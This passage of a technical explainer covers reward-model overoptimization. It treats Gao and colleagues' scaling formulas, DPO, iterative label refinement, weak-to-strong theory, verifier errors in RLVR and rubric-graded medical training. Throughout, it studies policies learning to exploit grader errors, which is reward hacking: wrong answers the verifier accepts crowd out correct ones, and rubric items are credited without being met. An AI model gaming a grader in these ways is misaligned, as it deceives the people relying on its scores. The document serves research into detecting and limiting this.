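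E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is always between 0 and 1. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, one more point of proxy reward adds half a point of gold reward. If the noise has nine times the variance, it adds a tenth of a point. Noise wastes part of the optimization, sometimes nearly all of it, but more proxy reward still means more gold reward. Gao and colleagues proved that approximately the same holds when the noise is confined to a narrow range instead of being normally distributed.

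Since gold reward fell in their experiments, either the noise had a different distribution or the errors were not independent of the answers. Noise with occasional enormous errors could produce some of the decline, because the highest scores would mostly go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, and gold reward would fall back towards its starting level. But best-of-n could not take it below that level, because a better answer would still be more likely to be selected than a worse one with the same error. A policy can only end up worse than it started if the grader's errors raise the scores of worse answers more than those of better ones.

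Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to this kind of error. As optimization proceeds, the policy's answers become less like those the reward model learned from, and features that used to indicate quality no longer do. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but not for extremely long answers. They interpret most of β as the result of this effect, and the difference between α and the rate at which the proxy reward rises as the result of random noise.

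### Why a peak in nats does not carry over between methods

Reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n largely because the two methods change the policy in different ways. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the initial policy already gives, and it changes their probabilities according to their scores alone, so KL grows slowly, roughly with log n. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the previous step's policy, and some of the resulting changes are unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy might start to prefer one of two equally good phrasings, which adds KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. However, a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL.

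With the invented coefficients β = 0.25 for best-of-n and β = 0.40 for reinforcement learning, gold reward peaks at 4 nats for best-of-n and 20 nats for reinforcement learning. A developer who stops reinforcement learning at best-of-n's peak gets a gold reward of 1.45, about four fifths of the maximum. Running best-of-n to 20 nats would be worse, with a gold reward of −0.54, although nobody could draw the billion or so answers this would take.

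Without a KL penalty, KL rises approximately with the square of the number of steps within a reinforcement learning run. A run that peaks at 20 nats after 400 steps would be at only 5 nats after 200, so it would use the second half of its KL budget much faster than the first.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh human feedback and training a new reward model partway through. Suppose there are k rounds that each cover an equal share of the total distance, with the same coefficients in every round. The total gold reward is then

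R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With k rounds of training, each against a new reward model, the peak moves to k times the original distance, and the gold reward there is also k times as high. In effect, each new reward model allows the same distance again. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail if the rounds become too short. The calculation also assumes that the labels for every new reward model are as good as the first, which may not be true if people find the later answers harder to judge.

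### Training directly on preferences

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a KL penalty built into the loss. Since the policy learns from a fixed dataset and no grader scores its new answers, one might expect it to avoid overoptimization.

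Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that methods such as DPO, which do not train a separate reward model, also overoptimize. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method. Their gold reward was the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written summary in the dataset.

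As the final KL increased, this win rate rose and then fell under all three methods, though IPO was less prone to the decline. The peak could also come early within a single run. The 6.9-billion-parameter models with weak KL penalties did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. The team evaluated only a handful of checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have been somewhat earlier or later.

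Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues to these win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from its starting value, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support measuring distance by the square root of KL, but they don't establish which of the two formulas is right, and the formulas can put the peak in different places. Neither curve can hold for arbitrarily long training, because a win rate can't go below zero.

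DPO can go wrong even though it has no separate grader, because the preference data constrain the policy only weakly. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible answers and a dataset with two conflicting comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, however likely C is. A policy that almost always answers C, which nobody has rated, can therefore fit the data as well as one that splits its probability evenly between A and B.

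The usual training statistics were little help in finding the peak. For models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate.

### Using comparisons to improve the labels

Researchers can also use a weak grader's comparisons to correct the data a model is trained to imitate. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) compares this approach with DPO.

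In most of the experiments, a small model stood in for an unreliable human supervisor. It wrote example solutions for a larger model to imitate, and a version of it with a classification head picked the better of two answers. The pairs ranged from a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one of 7 billion to a 2-billion-parameter model supervising one of 70 billion. The tasks were grade-school math, writing database queries, and following instructions safely.

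Imitation worked reasonably well, as it had in the classification experiments by Burns and colleagues. The larger model outperformed its supervisor on every task, but did worse than it would have with correct examples. Ye and colleagues then continued training with DPO, generating new answers in each round and having the small model compare them. This improved performance little or not at all, and sometimes reduced it.

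Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to edit the examples. Each round has these steps:

1. Split the examples into halves and train a copy of the larger model on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the half that it has not trained on.
3. Ask the small model to compare each new answer with the existing example.
4. Replace examples where the small model prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the most confident choices.
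5. Train a new model from the pretrained starting point on the edited dataset.

The table gives accuracy on grade-school math for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter supervisor.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on comparisons with the original examples | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| DPO with a loss designed for noisy preferences | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
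| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

In the second row, DPO learned from the same kind of comparison as label refinement, between a new answer and an original example, but its performance still declined. The results therefore probably differ because of how the two methods use the comparisons. The loss for noisy preferences slowed the decline but did not improve performance. Ye and colleagues suggest that this loss was designed for random errors, while the small model's errors were systematic.

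In the DPO results, fresh feedback from the same weak grader did not restart the budget. Each round used new answers and new comparisons, but the same small model made the comparisons, and accuracy fell in every round after the first.

Ye and colleagues think DPO was overoptimizing, and their experiments with different KL penalties support this. When a perfect grader supplied the comparisons, weaker penalties gave better results, and policies that moved further from their starting point improved more. When the small model supplied them, weak penalties made the policy worse, and only strong ones produced any improvement. But strong penalties kept the policy close to a starting point that already contained errors from the weak examples.

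Label refinement moved the policy further from its starting point than DPO did, even after one round, and accuracy still rose. The same KL can therefore come with an improvement under one training method and a decline under another, even with the same grader. A likely reason is that in label refinement the small model only chooses between two answers to a question and the policy imitates the result, so the policy is never trained to produce whatever the small model scores highest. The comparisons still mattered, since performance fell on every task when Ye and colleagues replaced examples with new answers without using the small model to compare them.

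Ye and colleagues also ran a study with people, who had one to two minutes to write each example and up to a minute for each comparison. When a 70-billion-parameter model was trained on this feedback, DPO with a weak KL penalty improved quickly and then leveled off, while DPO with a strong penalty improved slowly. Label refinement did better than both over two rounds. The results resembled those from the simulations with reliable comparisons, which suggests that people judged answers fairly well despite the time limits. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO and leave open whether the findings apply to PPO with a separate reward model.

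### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule linking the amount of preference data to the peak. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If a grader learned from M comparisons and the policy has a KL budget of K, the greatest possible gain in gold reward grows approximately as

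√min(log M, K)

In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy's gain cannot exceed the smaller of two limits. First, a policy that may move only K nats from one that knows nothing about the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information is. Second, a policy can't reliably choose an answer better than the best one it has information about. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many random draws is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

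The precise version of the second limit replaces 2M with 1 + 2pM, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. This accounts for how much a comparison on one prompt reveals about another. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a set of comparisons and a grader that come within a constant factor of the limit.

The practical advice is to let K grow in line with log(pM). Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the budget that the data can support. For best-of-n, doubling n uses about 0.7 more nats, so twice the data justifies choosing among twice as many answers. This estimate is optimistic, because the construction that Aouad and colleagues proved achievable has √M in place of M, which halves the increase to about 0.35 nats. If the data support 8 nats, doubling them raises the limit on the gain in gold reward by only about 4%.

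To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy then scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-n and exponential tilting, which reweights the sampled answers to favor those with high proxy scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward at any budget.

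When the preference labels had no noise, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peak rewards (R²). With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels in the full dataset, it explained about 95% to 96%. Formulas in which the gain grows with M or √M fitted much worse. But log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better with noisy labels and the smallest proxy. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that gold reward rises very slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

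The experiments tested the height of the peak, not whether it occurred where K equals log(pM). Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so a developer can use the formula to estimate how much to change the budget when the dataset grows, but not to calculate the budget itself.

The formula limits the possible gain and predicts a plateau once K exceeds log(pM), whereas Gao and colleagues observed a decline. The two are compatible because the construction by Aouad and colleagues uses an ideal grader, whose score for each answer is the best estimate of its gold reward given the comparisons. Raising that score never lowers expected gold reward. A trained reward model can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, so optimizing against it may start to lower gold reward well before K reaches log(pM), the point beyond which further optimization can't help even with an ideal grader.

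Aouad and colleagues leave training a policy against their proxies to future work. With reinforcement learning, the peak would probably come at a much higher KL, and there is no evidence yet that doubling the data would move it by 0.7 nats.

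## Why the gain comes first and the exploitation later

Training on a weak grader's judgments teaches a policy both the task and the grader's errors. If the policy learns the task faster than the errors, its real performance peaks partway through training. Imitation and reinforcement learning both tend to produce this order, but for different reasons.

### Imitation: strong features before weak ones

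Suppose a student's answers combine a number of features, and training reduces the squared difference between its answers and the grader's labels. If the steps are small, each feature changes at a rate proportional to what is still missing. The amount a of a feature that the student has learned by time t is then

a(t) = y · (1 − exp(−λt))

where y is the amount of the feature in the labels and λ is the speed of learning. Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Speed is high for features that are already prominent in the student's internal representation. Pretraining makes many true concepts prominent, but a particular grader's mistakes are less likely to be, so the student will usually learn them more slowly.

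A small invented example has just two features. One is the true signal, with size 1 and λ = 1. The other is the grader's error, with size 0.5 and λ = 0.05. A perfect student would learn all of the signal and none of the error, so the student's squared error on the real task is

E(t) = exp(−2t) + 0.25 · (1 − exp(−0.05t))²

The first term comes from the signal it has not yet learned, and the second from the grader's error it has learned.

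| Time | Signal learned | Grader's error learned | Squared error on the real task | Squared distance from the grader's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 1 | 63% | 5% | 0.136 | 0.362 |
| 3.2 | 96% | 15% | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10 | 100% | 39% | 0.039 | 0.092 |
| 60 | 100% | 95% | 0.226 | 0.001 |

The student does best at t ≈ 3.2, when almost no signal is left to learn. After that, its error rises towards the grader's own squared error of 0.25. The student gets closer to the grader's labels throughout training. It starts learning the grader's error at the first step, so the peak is where the harm from doing so begins to outweigh the remaining benefit.

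If the student learns the error ten times faster, with λ = 0.5, its squared error falls only to 0.115, at t ≈ 1.75. The student then removes at most 54% of the grader's squared error, compared with 97% before. Doubling both speeds, or doubling the learning rate, halves the time to the peak and leaves the gain unchanged. The gain depends on the ratio of the two speeds and the size of the grader's error.

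### What the theorems assume about the data

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student can beat its grader without pretraining, because it is larger. Both are two-layer networks. The bottom layer computes random features and stays fixed, so training adjusts only the top layer. The student has many more features than the grader.

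The student trains on unlimited data labeled by the grader, and early stopping is essential because a student that trains long enough ends up copying the grader. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the gain has inherent limits. The invented example suggests one reason to expect a limit. Training stops for every feature at once, so the student can't learn the last of the signal without also learning some of the error.

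*From Linear to Nonlinear* studies a student that learns its own features from a finite dataset. Each input has three patches, two with easy or hard signals about the correct label and one with noise. A hard signal can appear with a plus or a minus sign and still indicate the same label, so the grader, a linear model, can't learn from it. The student is a two-layer network, which can learn from hard signals.

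The grader labels almost every input with an easy signal correctly and guesses on the rest. In the paper's simulation, 30% of inputs had only hard signals, so guessing on them should have given the grader an accuracy of about 85%, and its actual accuracy was 85.1%. Another 30% of inputs had one easy and one hard signal. The grader labeled these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student could learn the hard signal from them.

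The number of weak labels determined what happened next:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted every one of them, largely by memorizing noise, and did about as well as the grader.
- With 2,000 labels, training accuracy again rose faster than test accuracy at first, but the student ended up clearly better than the grader.
- With 20,000 labels, test accuracy was nearly perfect early in training, while the student still disagreed with the grader's wrong labels. Further training made it worse.

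For the smaller datasets, the paper proves that the outcome depends on the quantity

n · p² · v⁴ / (σ⁴ · d)

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, v the strength of the hard signals, σ the noise level and d the number of dimensions. Above a certain constant, the student fits all the labels and still has a very low test error. Below a similar constant, it is wrong on at least 12% as many inputs as there are inputs with only hard signals. Because p is squared, doubling the share of inputs with both signals is worth as much as four times the labels. Neither result requires early stopping.

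For the large dataset, the paper proves that at some point in training the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those the grader labeled wrongly. The simulations show performance declining afterward, but the paper does not prove this. The proposed explanation is that correct labels dominate early training because they are the majority. Examples the student already fits have little influence on further training, so once it fits the correct labels, the wrong labels on inputs with only hard signals have more influence, and the student starts to unlearn the hard signals.

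This mechanism differs from the one in the invented example because it doesn't require the student to learn the errors slowly. The errors can gain relative influence simply because the correct labels stop affecting the student.

The paper also reports tests on altered images of handwritten digits, in which each student trained for 300 passes through the data. The average difference from the grader was −1.4 percentage points with 500 weak labels, +2.4 with 1,000, +2.0 with 1,500 and +0.7 with 2,000 or 2,500. This fits the theory, in which more weak labels first help and then make stopping on time more important. But each figure averages only five runs, and results varied between runs by about as much as these differences.

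A student can fit every weak label without harm even when the grader is barely better than guessing. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved this for linear classifiers that have many more features than training examples. Each classifier takes the smallest weights that fit all its labels exactly. The true label depends on one feature in a group with higher variance than the rest, and the student's features favor this group more than the grader's do. The student can represent the grader exactly, so its success doesn't come from being unable to copy it.

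The grader learns from n true labels and then labels nᵘ new examples for the student. The student has nᵖ features, of which nʳ are favored, and the favored ones hold a fraction n^(−q) of the total variance. With q′ and r′ as the grader's versions of q and r, the student's error goes to zero as n grows if

u > q′ + r′ − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and goes to 50% if u is smaller than the right-hand side. The proof also requires that there are not too many weak labels.

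One setting Wu and Sahai simulated had p = 2, q = r = 0.6, q′ = 0.9 and r′ = 0.5. The formula puts the threshold at u = 1, and the result holds up to u = 1.2. For a grader with 1,000 true labels and a student with a million features, that range is 1,000 to about 4,000 weak labels. These figures are a rough guide, because the theorem describes the limit of large n, and in the simulations accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping at a threshold.

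The student can fit the wrong labels harmlessly because it spreads their effect over a very large number of features, each of which matters little for a new input. The evidence for the true feature adds up across labels. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the grader instead once the weak labels greatly outnumber the features, but they did not prove this.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. A developer can't tell which case applies by counting parameters. Large language models have far more parameters than fine-tuning examples, but that doesn't guarantee that fitting the labels is harmless. Some of the students that Burns and colleagues trained got worse within one pass through the data.

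### Reinforcement learning: rare answers take time to grow

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from answers it already gives. If answers that exploit the grader are rare at first, they have little effect on performance for a while, even if training favors them from the start.

In another invented example, 30% of a policy's answers are correct at the start, 2% are wrong but accepted by the grader, and 68% are rejected. Each kind of answer has a weight, and its share of answers is its weight divided by the total weight. Every training step multiplies the weight of correct answers by exp(0.05) and the weight of wrong accepted answers by exp(0.07), and leaves the weight of rejected answers unchanged. The proxy reward is the share of answers that the grader accepts.

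| Step | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 57% | 6% | 37% | 63% |
| 63 | 75% | 18% | 7% | 93% |
| 100 | 66% | 33% | 1% | 99% |
| 135 | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 22% | 78% | 0% | 100% |

Accuracy rises at first because correct answers and wrong answers that the grader accepts both replace rejected answers, and the correct ones start out 15 times as common. By step 63, few rejected answers are left, so the wrong accepted answers then gain mainly at the expense of correct ones. From about step 178, the policy is less accurate than it was before training.

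Let a be the growth rate of correct answers and b the higher growth rate of wrong accepted ones. Accuracy rises as long as a times the share of rejected answers is larger than (b − a) times the share of wrong accepted answers. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.07, the peak comes when wrong accepted answers are 2.5 times as common as rejected ones. If N and H are the initial shares of rejected and wrong accepted answers, this happens at step

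t* = (1/b) · log[ a·N / ((b − a)·H) ]

The table below shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The last column gives the KL divergence per answer from the initial policy, assuming training changes only the shares of the three kinds of answer and not the mix within each.

| Starting point and growth rates | Peak step | Accuracy at the peak | Gain in accuracy | Proxy reward at the peak | KL at the peak |
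|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 63 | 75% | 45 points | 93% | 0.92 nats |
| Only 1% wrong accepted answers at the start | 74 | 83% | 53 points | 95% | 1.02 nats |
| 60% correct at the start, 38% rejected | 55 | 88% | 28 points | 96% | 0.38 nats |
| Wrong accepted answers grow by exp(0.06) | 86 | 84% | 54 points | 97% | 1.03 nats |
| Wrong accepted answers grow by exp(0.10) | 35 | 56% | 26 points | 78% | 0.63 nats |

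Halving the initial share of wrong answers that the grader accepts delays the peak by only about 10 steps, because the peak's timing depends on the logarithm of that share. Making these answers a thousand times rarer would delay it by about 100 steps. In a real run, the delay could be longer and less predictable, since training can't reinforce an answer until the policy happens to produce it.

The policy that starts at 60% peaks earlier and higher, but gains less. It has fewer rejected answers to replace, so the benefit runs out sooner.

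Doubling both growth rates would halve the number of steps to the peak without changing the KL there. The KL at the peak does depend on the starting point and the grader's errors, and it ranges from 0.38 to 1.03 nats in the table.

### When training favors wrong answers over correct ones

The example assumes that wrong answers the grader accepts grow faster than correct ones. Higher scores for the wrong answers would explain this. But a pass/fail verifier gives both kinds the same reward, so any difference in growth must have another cause.

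Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the conditions under which this happens. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automated check scores each answer.) They assumed a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of its acceptance rate. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy is then p(1 − q), and it falls when

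p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the accuracy lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong, and the right side is the accuracy gained as the verifier accepts more answers. In the invented example, q starts rising at the first step and goes from 6% to 19% at the peak, but the inequality does not hold until step 63.

Whether q rises depends on how the policy's parameters link different answers. For each kind of answer, there is a direction in which changing the parameters raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Write s_G for this gradient for correct answers, s_H for wrong accepted answers and s_N for rejected ones. Moya and colleagues showed that q increases exactly when

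(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrong accepted answers over correct ones. Suppose rejected answers tend to be long, correct ones shorter, and wrong accepted ones shorter still. Training that makes the policy briefer would then help the wrong accepted answers most. The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It grows with q because wrong accepted answers contribute to the gradient in proportion to how common they already are.

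In the simplest case, one prompt has one answer of each kind, and a separate parameter controls each answer. Under the condition, q then rises only if the wrong accepted answer is already more common than the correct one. A policy that started with 30% correct and 2% wrong accepted answers would therefore become less prone to exploitation, the opposite of what happens in the invented example. Rare wrong answers can take over only if something else favors them, such as positive leakage or a higher score.

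Moya and colleagues tested the conditions in a small simulated task, where they could calculate every probability exactly. The task had eight prompts, each with 16 possible answers of each kind, and all answers shared four parameters. The verifier accepted two thirds of answers at the start. The researchers varied the initial value of q and the features of the rejected answers, which changed the leakage.

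| Initial q | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Sum | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

The three rows with an initial q of 30% had the same verifier and the same initial accuracy, 47%. Only the rejected answers differed, and this alone made the peak come earlier or removed it within the period tested. The peak therefore could not be predicted from the verifier's error rate on the policy's initial answers alone. Replacing the four shared parameters with a small neural network gave the same pattern for initial q values of 10%, 30% and 50%.

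The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits by a given rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. They first fine-tuned the model on a mix of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

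| Fine-tuning mixture (correct / copied hint / rejected) | Accepted before → after | Correct before → after | q before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |

These are averages over five runs for each mixture. Nearly all correct answers disappeared within a run of only 320 sampled answers. This confirms that a verifier can push a real language model towards wrong answers even when it rewards them no more than correct ones.

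This experiment is weaker evidence about when accuracy peaks. The researchers had taught the model to copy hints before reinforcement learning began, and wrong answers that the grader accepted were already more common than correct ones. Exploitation therefore did not have to grow from a small share, and accuracy fell without a reported gain first. The researchers also used no KL penalty, and the two mixtures produced different starting models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the initial value of q.

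The conditions describe only how the policy is changing at a given moment. The gradients and q change during training, so a policy that meets the condition for exploitation to grow at one point may not meet it later. Real training also uses sampled answers and finite steps, and some verifiers reject correct answers, which the derivation assumes never happens.

### When there is no peak

In the imitation example, accuracy doesn't decline if the student can't represent the grader's error at all (λ = 0 for the error). The student's squared error then falls to zero and stays there. The same is roughly true when the grader's mistakes are independent and random and there is plenty of data. Accuracy also may not decline when the student fits the weak labels by spreading their errors over many unimportant features, as in Wu and Sahai's theorem.

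The peak can also disappear if the student learns the grader's errors too quickly. If the student learned the signal and the error at the same speed, its best squared error would be 0.20, slightly better than the grader's 0.25. If it learned the error at least twice as fast as the signal, its squared error would approach 0.25 from above, so it would never beat the grader and stopping early would only make it worse.

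In the reinforcement learning example, accuracy keeps rising if accepted wrong answers grow no faster than correct ones. With equal growth rates, both kinds replace the rejected answers in their original ratio of 15 correct to 1 wrong. The grader's errors then limit accuracy to about 94%, but further training does not lower it. Accuracy also keeps rising if the policy never produces a wrong answer that the grader accepts.

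At the other extreme, accuracy falls from the first step if wrong answers that the grader accepts are common enough at the start. With the example's growth rates, this would happen to a policy whose answers are initially 30% correct, 50% wrong but accepted, and 20% rejected. Its proxy reward would rise from 80% towards 100%, but its accuracy would never rise above 30%.

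## Adjusting the budget to the quality of the grader

A better grader could delay the peak, raise it, or remove the decline. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, larger reward models led to later and higher peaks. Experiments with language models as judges mostly show the same pattern. But two graders that are right equally often can fail in very different ways during training, so a developer can't work out the budget from accuracy alone.

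### A more accurate grader for the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues did their medical run twice, first with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and then with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B disagreed with the reference panel on 7.9% of rubric items, compared with 17.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the policy's scores on HealthBench, which neither grader helped to mark.

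| Training step | Trained against GPT-4o-mini | Trained against GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |
| 50 | 0.2445 | 0.2447 |
| 100 | 0.2545 | 0.2660 |
| 200 | **0.2925** | 0.3029 |
| 350 | 0.2847 | **0.3190** |
| 450 | 0.2773 | 0.3159 |

The choice of grader made no difference for the first 50 steps. The run with the better grader then peaked about 150 steps later than the other run, and its gain over the untrained model was a third larger. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this run as improving up to the final checkpoint, but the highest score in their table is at step 350. The run ended about 100 steps after that, so a later decline is possible.

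Suppose a developer found that the score peaked at step 200 with GPT-4o-mini, then switched to GPT-OSS-120B and kept the 200-step budget. The score would rise from 0.2925 to 0.3029, only about 40% of the improvement available from the better grader. If the developer instead kept GPT-4o-mini and trained for 350 steps, the score would fall from 0.2925 to 0.2847.

To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they had the policy answer the same 300 test questions and looked for rubric items that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected, weighted by the value of each item:

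exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

If the grader newly credits items worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects the 3-point item, the rate is 30%. An item that even one panel model accepts does not count as exploited, so the measure probably understates the grader's mistakes.

A grader's error rate before training gives a rough idea of where the exploitation rate will start. On medical questions, the panel gave the untrained policy 24.6% of the available credit. GPT-4o-mini wrongly failed 6.8% of items and wrongly passed 10.3%, so if the panel also passed roughly 24.6% of items, GPT-4o-mini passed about 24.6 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.1%. About 37% of its passes (10.3/28.1) were therefore wrong. The table compares this estimate with the measured exploitation rates.

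| Questions and grader | Items wrongly passed before training | Estimated share of passes that were wrong | Measured exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 37% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 43% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 18% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 17% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

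The estimate is close to the initial rate on medical questions and too low on science questions, especially for GPT-4o-mini. It also can't show whether the rate will rise, because the error rate is based on mistakes on answers from the untrained policy, which has not yet learned to produce the answers that the grader misjudges.

The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a policy can still be improving when the rate is high. On science questions, the panel rejected 63% of new credits from the start, yet its score for the policy rose from 0.302 to 0.357 by step 250. The panel's score falls only when the policy loses more deserved credit than it gains, and the exploitation rate does not count losses. Even an unchanged policy would have a rate above zero, because its answers vary from one sample to the next and some would earn credit by mistake.

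GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed almost twice as many items in science as in medicine, but the policy's late decline was no larger in science. By step 450, the panel's score had lost about 9% of its gain in science and 15% in medicine. The gain itself differed more, at 0.055 in science and 0.134 in medicine. In this comparison, more grader errors went with a smaller peak gain rather than a steeper decline, but the evidence is weak because the questions also differed.

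Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrong credits from all four runs by the kind of mistake. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix was almost the same. Overall, 36% were for partly met items, 35% for implied claims and 29% for loose matches. The better grader therefore had the same weaknesses but showed them less often, and more optimization might still have found them.

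The team trained against only two graders, so the relation between accuracy and the position of the peak rests on two data points. They also measured how often other graders agreed with the panel. GPT-OSS-20B agreed on 90.4% of medical items, almost as often as the model six times its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 61.9% and wrongly passed 37.1%, although it has 30 billion parameters and the policy has seven billion. Size is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a grader's errors.

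### Mistakes in the rubric

A more accurate grader applies the rubric more faithfully, but the rubric itself may describe a good answer poorly. This is why, even with GPT-OSS-120B as the training grader, the panel could prefer the trained policy when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it.

The panel rated answers without a rubric, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. After training against GPT-OSS-120B on medical questions, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with GPT-OSS-120B and by 2.26 with GPT-4o-mini, and in science it fell by 0.31 and 1.65. The better grader reduced the loss by more than half in both domains, but even in the best case, the science run with GPT-OSS-120B,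 the judges preferred the trained policy on only 37.6% of prompts.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Less than 9% rewarded answers for being correct or leaving out unwanted content. During training, the share of the first kind of item that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether reweighting the rubrics would change the result.

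HealthBench also uses rubrics, although they give more weight to avoiding errors. When the same judges compared HealthBench answers without the rubric, a majority preferred the untrained model on 57% of the questions with a clear verdict. The answers had probably become somewhat worse by standards outside the rubric, which makes it less reassuring that the HealthBench score did not decline with GPT-OSS-120B.

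The panel was also not clearly better than the stronger grader at predicting human judgments. Mahmoud and colleagues tested both against pass-or-fail labels from medical experts, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Comparing a grader with a reference can reveal only the errors that the reference does not share.

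### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu and colleagues tested more judges over longer runs. They trained the simplest judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 examples to predict the gold judge's scores directly. They then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Larger judges generally delayed the fall in gold reward and led to a higher peak, but every policy ended in severe reward hacking, whatever the size of the judge. Liu and colleagues give no rule for how many extra steps a larger judge allows.

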